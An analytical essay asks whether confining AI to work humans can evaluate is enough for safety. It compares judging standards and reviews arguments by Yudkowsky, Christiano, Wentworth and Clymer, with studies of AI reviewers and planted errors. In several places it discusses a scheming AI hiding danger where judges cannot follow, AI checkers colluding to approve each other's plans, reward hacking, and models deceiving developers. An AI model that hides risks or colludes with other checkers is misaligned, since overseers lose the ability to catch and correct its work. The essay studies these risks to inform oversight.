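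Institutions can correct the experimental part of the research. Other laboratories can repeat a test on a present-day model, and a mistake usually wastes only time and money. But a failure of the assessment itself may not be survivable. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025) argues that progress has been smooth, and that today's well-aligned models can monitor slightly more capable ones. If the steps are small, early failures may be mild enough to learn from. But that progress has come from what Leike describes as alignment "on easy mode", with models whose work people can still read.

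AI reviewers can find mistakes that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers did better than the top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of whether their points were correct, important and backed by evidence. But their points overlapped far more than those of human reviewers, so an all-AI panel would offer fewer perspectives.

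In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers combined caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A safety assessment may depend on this kind of missing information, such as a failed test that an agent left out or an assumption that no paper states. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and psychology papers may be easier to check than alignment research.

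A proof checker could verify a theorem about a training method, but someone would first have to define scheming formally and show that the definition fits a real system.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of the assisted standard. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would give a developer a detection rate for this kind of work, but it would not cover mistaken assumptions that both teams share, since nobody would think to plant them.

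## Whether human-evaluable work is enough, standard by standard

If reviewers with AI help missed most of the hidden errors in the test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, a developer with an evaluability ceiling would have to keep AI systems away from much alignment research. Some people think a developer could give up such work and still get most of what people want from advanced AI. Others think work that people can check is too weak for the most important job, stopping someone else's AI from causing a catastrophe.

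### The case that little would be lost

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes preventing the development of AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which has at most two of these properties. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" this way. Nuclear physics, for example, already has human experts, who need better instruments more than an artificial colleague. Aguirre counts slower progress on cures for diseases as a real drawback, but he thinks nearly everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a delayed technology, whereas a disaster might be permanent. The exceptions include people who would die waiting, such as many who now have the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat.

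Aguirre's proposal limits which systems developers may build, while an evaluability ceiling limits which work people may act on. Under his proposal, AlphaGo counts as a tool, even though no expert would have approved its most famous move in advance. His conditions for human control are closer to a ceiling, because they require people to make the important decisions and, where a system acts by itself, require someone to state and justify its probability of failure. Aguirre expects researchers and institutions with AI tools to judge this, so he assumes the institutional and tool-assisted standards. He argues that little would be lost but doesn't estimate how much.

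In his essay on verification, Jason Wei predicts that AI will be much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify, because those are the easiest to train on. If he is right, that is another reason to expect only a small loss from a ceiling at human-evaluable work, since it would mostly exclude work at which AI is weaker anyway. Some of that work may still be very valuable.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the goal. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success partly as being able to get "some significant portion" of the benefits of superintelligent AI. New medicines and theorems would count towards that. But the best-known argument that the ceiling is too low concerns a different goal, stopping a reckless developer from building a dangerous system, and medicines and theorems would not achieve it.

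### Yudkowsky's item 30

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Item 30 is about *pivotal acts*, meaning acts powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky argues that a harmless AI is not enough, because other developers will build harmful ones. His example of a "pivotal act" that would stop them is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a rough measure of the power required. If people could already carry out a pivotal act, they wouldn't need an AI to plan it. The AI must therefore know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. People then can't rely on their own knowledge to work out everything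 else those actions will do.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI whose actions people could fully foresee would have to be much weaker than people in the field where it acts, because nobody could foresee that much about a person of equal ability who was trying to fool them. He concludes that if an AI's output is powerful enough to save the world, people can't make it safe to use by checking it.

The judge in this argument reads a complete plan and has to use human knowledge to foresee its effects before anyone acts. Elsewhere on the list, Yudkowsky compares such a judge to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics they don't know. They couldn't judge the design by reading it, but they could build the machine and feel the air.

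Yudkowsky separately rules out trial and error because he thinks the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He grants that ordinary science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also doubts that AI checkers would help, because sufficiently intelligent systems could make a deal to approve each other's plans. Item 30 on its own is an argument against relying on individuals and panels, and his case against institutional and assisted judgment depends on these further claims.

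In item 30, Yudkowsky moves too quickly from people not knowing an answer to their being unable to check one. Nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to find one, yet people could confirm that it was valid. He can reply that a proof's validity follows from fixed rules, while the effects of a plan depend on the whole world. But his standard is very lenient, since he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A judge could overlook many side effects and still meet that standard, as long as they noticed the plans that would kill everyone.

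Whether a judge would notice those plans depends largely on whether the AI is hiding the danger. A judge who understands half of a plan may catch many dangerous side effects if they are accidental, but a hostile AI would put the danger in the half the judge doesn't understand.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He dislikes the idea of pivotal acts, and thinks the claim that people couldn't check them is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. When a reader asked for examples, he named research papers in computer science, theories in physics, software, GPUs and quantum computers.

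The judges in Christiano's examples have much more information and help than Yudkowsky's. A reviewer of a machine learning paper may need to inspect the code or see an independent team repeat the result. A software reviewer can run the program, ask the programmer for explanations and demand good tests. Buyers of a quantum computer can experiment on it. Christiano therefore assumes experts who have help, time and usually a chance to try the product. His examples are good evidence that such experts can judge a lot of advanced technical work, but they provide little evidence about whether experts can judge a plan that nobody can safely try.

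Readers also objected that the examples involve people who are mostly trying to do good work. Checking is harder in espionage or fraud, where someone is trying to deceive the judge. Christiano answered that a company could probably design a useless chip that looks useful to careful inspectors, but that this seems much harder than designing a useful one. Recognising a correct explanation of the chip's flaw would also be much easier than designing the deception. This is a reasonable defence of the assisted standard, provided somebody finds and explains the flaw.

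Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky over trial and error may matter more. Christiano expects that researchers can study reward hacking on a small scale and measure whether their remedies work. If AI systems that deceive their developers turn out to be a problem, he thinks researchers will more likely than not be able to study them the same way. If he is right, people can learn from many safe failures before the dangerous attempt, though they would still have to judge whether the lessons apply to it.

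### Wentworth's refrigerator

John Wentworth's example of a program that halts disproved only the claim that checking is always easier than producing. His *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) makes a broader case. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, he would usually expect to find a defect worth paying to remove. Buyers don't know to look for these defects, so they don't affect sales, and manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

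Wentworth's judge is a shopper with limited time and expertise, but the argument also counts against institutions. A market has competing firms and years of customer experience, and in his view it still leaves most goods with such defects. In another of his examples, 100 workers build a product that works only if every worker gets their part right. If it fails, finding the faulty part may itself be a large and expensive project.

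One reader replied that a refrigerator's hidden flaws matter to the argument only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. That is a good answer for refrigerators, because most people who hire others want work better than their own and can live with some defects. But it doesn't work well where a single hidden defect could be fatal.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the customer's ignorance is the main obstacle to delegating research. Suppose someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet, so its answer had nothing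 to do with the action. The tools all worked, but nobody asked the right question, and trying again doesn't help because nobody knows that anything has gone wrong.

A review published under that essay objects that people can understand many ideas they couldn't have invented. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone who hadn't. Wentworth recommends that the customer learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. He also thinks delegating most alignment work to AI has a significant chance of succeeding. His argument therefore applies mainly to judges who don't know the subject, and less to a panel of specialists.

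In the discussion of the halting program, a reader challenged Wentworth to find software with a security flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. The reader had looked at entries to a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice real counterexamples, and that juries often can't tell which lawyer is right. As a test, the reader suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. This would show how fast confirmation gets harder, but not how many flaws nobody finds, and finding the flaw was the difficult part in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates.

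### A textbook written by AI

In another forum proposal, an AI system with the ability of ten mathematicians like Terence Tao, working for 20 years, writes a textbook on how to align AI, and a panel of today's experts checks it. People keep the system isolated while it works, then erase its memory, have it write several more textbooks and compare them. The proposer thinks an AI would surpass people at mathematics long before it could deceive them, because humans evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics.

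Critics replied that the book would have to be about agents, deception and security, so its author would need to understand all three. They also doubted that proving theorems is the hard part of alignment, because someone first has to work out what to prove. An expert who reads a flawless proof may not notice that it rests on the wrong definition of a safe system.

The extra textbooks would help less than they seem to, because erasing a system's memory doesn't remove errors it learned in training, and the same errors could appear in every textbook.

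Yudkowsky also uses a textbook as a metaphor. He thinks that if one arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he accepts that a book could be enough. But readers could trust that book because they would know a century of science had tested its methods, whereas experts would have to judge an AI's textbook before anyone had tried its advice on the systems that matter.

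### From 12-month tasks to Dyson spheres

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Joshua Clymer replied in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) that the first AI people need to trust "doesn't need to be able to do much more work than we can evaluate".

In one of Clymer's scenarios, developers train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months and that people can still check reliably. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system would help build one for harder tasks, and so on. The weaker agents could oversee a stronger one by working together to grade it. They could also collect forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers from the system they are training.

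A sceptical reader asked how people would oversee the later systems. Clymer compared this to asking how people would oversee superintelligences building Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy. In Clymer's view, people wouldn't, but a slightly weaker superintelligence would, and an even weaker one would have overseen that one. In this plan, human-evaluable work is enough to start a chain of AI systems, but the later systems do work that no person can judge. Clymer's optimism therefore doesn't support the claim that AI could achieve the same things while doing only work that people can evaluate.

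Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that nobody should trust a smarter one until it is solved. Clymer thinks thousands of agents that each do year-long tasks might be enough. Leike argued similarly in 2026 that people would only have to judge an AI researcher about as good as they are. Bowkis and colleagues think even that researcher's safety assessment could mislead people.

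If each handover in Clymer's chain had an independent 2% chance of going wrong unnoticed, a chain of 20 would succeed about 67% of the time. Clymer expects trustworthy systems to get better at building trustworthy successors, which would lower the risk at later steps. But if one system were scheming, its successors would probably be less trustworthy.

### One plan or many steps

A sceptic and an optimist can both be right if the sceptic means that one person can't make a pivotal act safe by reading the plan beforehand, and the optimist means that institutions and assisted experts can check many small steps that together lead to a new medicine or a better computer. The Riemann proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky, nor does the air conditioner refute Christiano, because each example involves a different judge, and usually a different task, from the claim it is used against.

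Checking work in small steps can help a lot. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) studies a language model that must produce text meeting certain constraints. A *process verifier* checks whether an unfinished text can still be completed successfully. The paper shows mathematically that, even in very simple settings, such a verifier can make an otherwise intractable problem tractable.

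Suppose a task requires 30 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. Someone who can test only complete combinations may need up to 2³⁰ tests, about a billion. If a verifier can check after each choice whether success is still possible, 30 tests are enough, because when one option is rejected, the other must be right.

The verifier has to know whether the work can still succeed, and people often don't. A doctor who sees promising results from a mid-stage trial can't tell whether the drug will succeed in the next one. The overseer in MONA has to estimate how much an action will help later, and can be wrong. Checking small steps works best where people can test each step or undo it.

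Yudkowsky and Christiano would still disagree even if they agreed on who should judge the work. They differ over whether people will learn enough about stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones, and over how much time there will be to learn. Evidence can bear on both questions, but it can't settle a dispute in which one side is talking about what a reader can judge from a plan and the other about what a laboratory can judge in ten years.

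### Five kinds of work

The speeds and reliabilities in this table are rough, and they describe work of typical difficulty for each kind.

| Work | Individual | Panel | Institutional | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Verdict in days if the proof is short; can miss subtle errors | Verdict in days to years; usually reliable, but may not finish | Verdict over years; reliable if others build on the result | Verdict in minutes to hours once the proof is formal; near certain on logic, but people must check the statement |
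| A drug | A guess in minutes; unreliable | A forecast in days or weeks; tends to be too hopeful | Verdict in about ten years; good on common harms, weak on rare ones | Finds problems in existing data within hours; no verdict on benefit without a trial |
| A large software system | No verdict on the whole | Verdict on parts in weeks or months; misses many flaws | Partial verdict over months or years of use; improves with repairs | Finds many flaws in hours; can rule out only those that somebody has formally defined |
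| An economic policy | An opinion in hours; unreliable | A forecast in weeks; uncertain | Partial verdict in months or years; fair if there is a good comparison | Checks calculations and assumptions in hours; no verdict on the outcome |
| A plan for aligning a stronger AI | No dependable verdict | An opinion in weeks or months; reliability unknown | Verdict on safe experiments in months; none on a final step that people can't undo | Finds errors in experiments within days; reliability on the whole plan unknown |

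Of the kinds of work compared here, only theorems can be judged most reliably by the fastest standard. Proof-checking software accepted the Riemann proof within a day, while twelve referees couldn't finish checking the Kepler proof. One expert can quickly judge a proof as short as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but may miss an error, as readers of Kempe's four-color proof did. A theorem without an agreed formal statement takes longer to check, as the Yang–Mills proof did.

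Only the institutional standard yields a verdict on whether a drug benefits patients. Chemists' quick choices and specialists' hopeful forecasts are poor substitutes. An AI critic might detect that patients with weak kidneys did badly in a trial, but it can't supply results for patients nobody has treated. Even institutional review leaves rare harms to be discovered after approval.

Users get feedback on software much faster than on a drug, but there is too much code for one person to read. Wentworth points out that someone who outsources part of an app has to ask both whether the code does what they want and whether it is secure. They can partly answer the first question by using the app. An AI system can prove that the code is insecure by producing a working attack, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the code is secure. Flaws also still have to be repaired after they are found,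 as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows.

A formal proof could settle more, but Wentworth thinks specifying what you want in a formal language usually takes at least as much work as writing the code. AI may reduce that work, but you would still need to decide what to ask for.

Economic policies are harder to judge because people rarely see what would have happened without them. Experts also get too little feedback on long-term forecasts to develop reliable intuition. Cities can sometimes run a trial. In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers for entering and leaving the centre for about seven months, and traffic across the boundary fell by roughly a fifth. The city's voters then narrowly supported the charge, while most of the surrounding towns that held votes opposed it. The trial showed how the charge affected traffic, but not whose convenience should count for more. Most policies get no such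 trial, and published findings in the social sciences often fail to replicate.

The alignment plan is the only item in the table for which no standard gives a dependable verdict. Repeated experiments and AI reviewers can test parts of the plan, but nobody has measured how often people correctly judge whether this evidence applies to a stronger system. The problem is worst when the next system is much more capable. If it is only slightly stronger and its failures would be mild, the institutional standard may work, as Clymer hopes.

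### Objections to a generous standard

A generous standard counts work as human-evaluable if institutions or assisted experts can judge it. Yudkowsky would object that their judgment takes too long, because less careful developers will catch up in the meantime. He expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A developer with a six-month lead has time for a day of proof checking but not for a four-year trial.

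Competition is a problem only if rivals can skip the check. A drug company doesn't lose its market by running long trials, because regulators require them of its competitors too. For a similar reason, Aguirre wants limits on AI to bind everyone. But Yudkowsky argues that even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. That is a good reason not to rely on a voluntary ceiling at one company, but it doesn't follow that the company's work would be safer without checks.

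Carlsmith notes that difficulties in evaluating work also slow research on making AI more capable, so they hold back careless developers to some extent too. Companies will also pay for better evaluation wherever poor evaluation limits useful automation. But mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and the solutions may come too late for alignment research.

The objection that people end up trusting the AI they are meant to check applies to the assisted standard only where the assistant offers its opinion instead of something people can check, such as a formal proof or a working attack. Yudkowsky's worry about AI systems making deals with each other applies mainly to future systems. In one version, a checker approves a dangerous design because it can verify that the designer will share the gains, and Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences couldn't do this. The more ordinary problem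 with present-day checkers is their shared mistakes.

When people evaluate an alignment plan, they may have only an AI assistant's opinion on the most important questions. Clymer's chain depends on trusting AI, as Clymer openly acknowledges, so anyone who adopts it should defend that trust directly instead of calling the later work human-evaluable.

A generous standard may also stop limiting anything. If institutions can take many years to judge work by its results, they can judge almost any act, including a disastrous one. They correctly judged the introduction of cane toads a mistake, but only after the harm was irreversible. To limit anything, the standard has to require a verdict before that point, with a stated error rate and a deadline after which undecided work counts as rejected.

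With those conditions, a developer could still start a drug trial, run a temporary road charge or publish a formally checked theorem. It couldn't release a self-spreading organism, or use an untested plan to align an AI if nobody could reverse a failure. This would rule out the kind of pivotal act Yudkowsky thinks is necessary. If he is right that nothing weaker will prevent a catastrophe, even a generous ceiling is too low to prevent one. It could still be high enough for most of the medicine and science that Aguirre wants.

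### The objection to a strict standard

Under a strict standard, one person must be able to judge the whole work unaided, which rules out much that people already do safely. An airliner would fail, as would most of Christiano's examples. Nobody can certify a modern GPU by reading its design, for instance, though engineers can test one thoroughly. Wentworth's 100-worker project would also fail, although companies often complete projects of that size.

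Defenders of the strict standard can reply that this safety record comes from aircraft designed by humans. Engineers who design a wing are usually trying to build a good one, and they fly in aircraft themselves, whereas an AI system may have been trained against the inspectors' judgment. The airliner's record therefore shows that a strict ceiling would mean giving up a lot, but not that the same inspectors could safely approve an AI's design.

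A developer can reduce that doubt without going back to a single judge, for example by testing the inspectors with planted flaws and loading finished wings on the ground until they break. When work allows such tests, using a strict standard means giving up a great deal for little extra safety. Using it may mean giving up nothing when nobody can test or undo an act, because the act would fail the more generous standards too.
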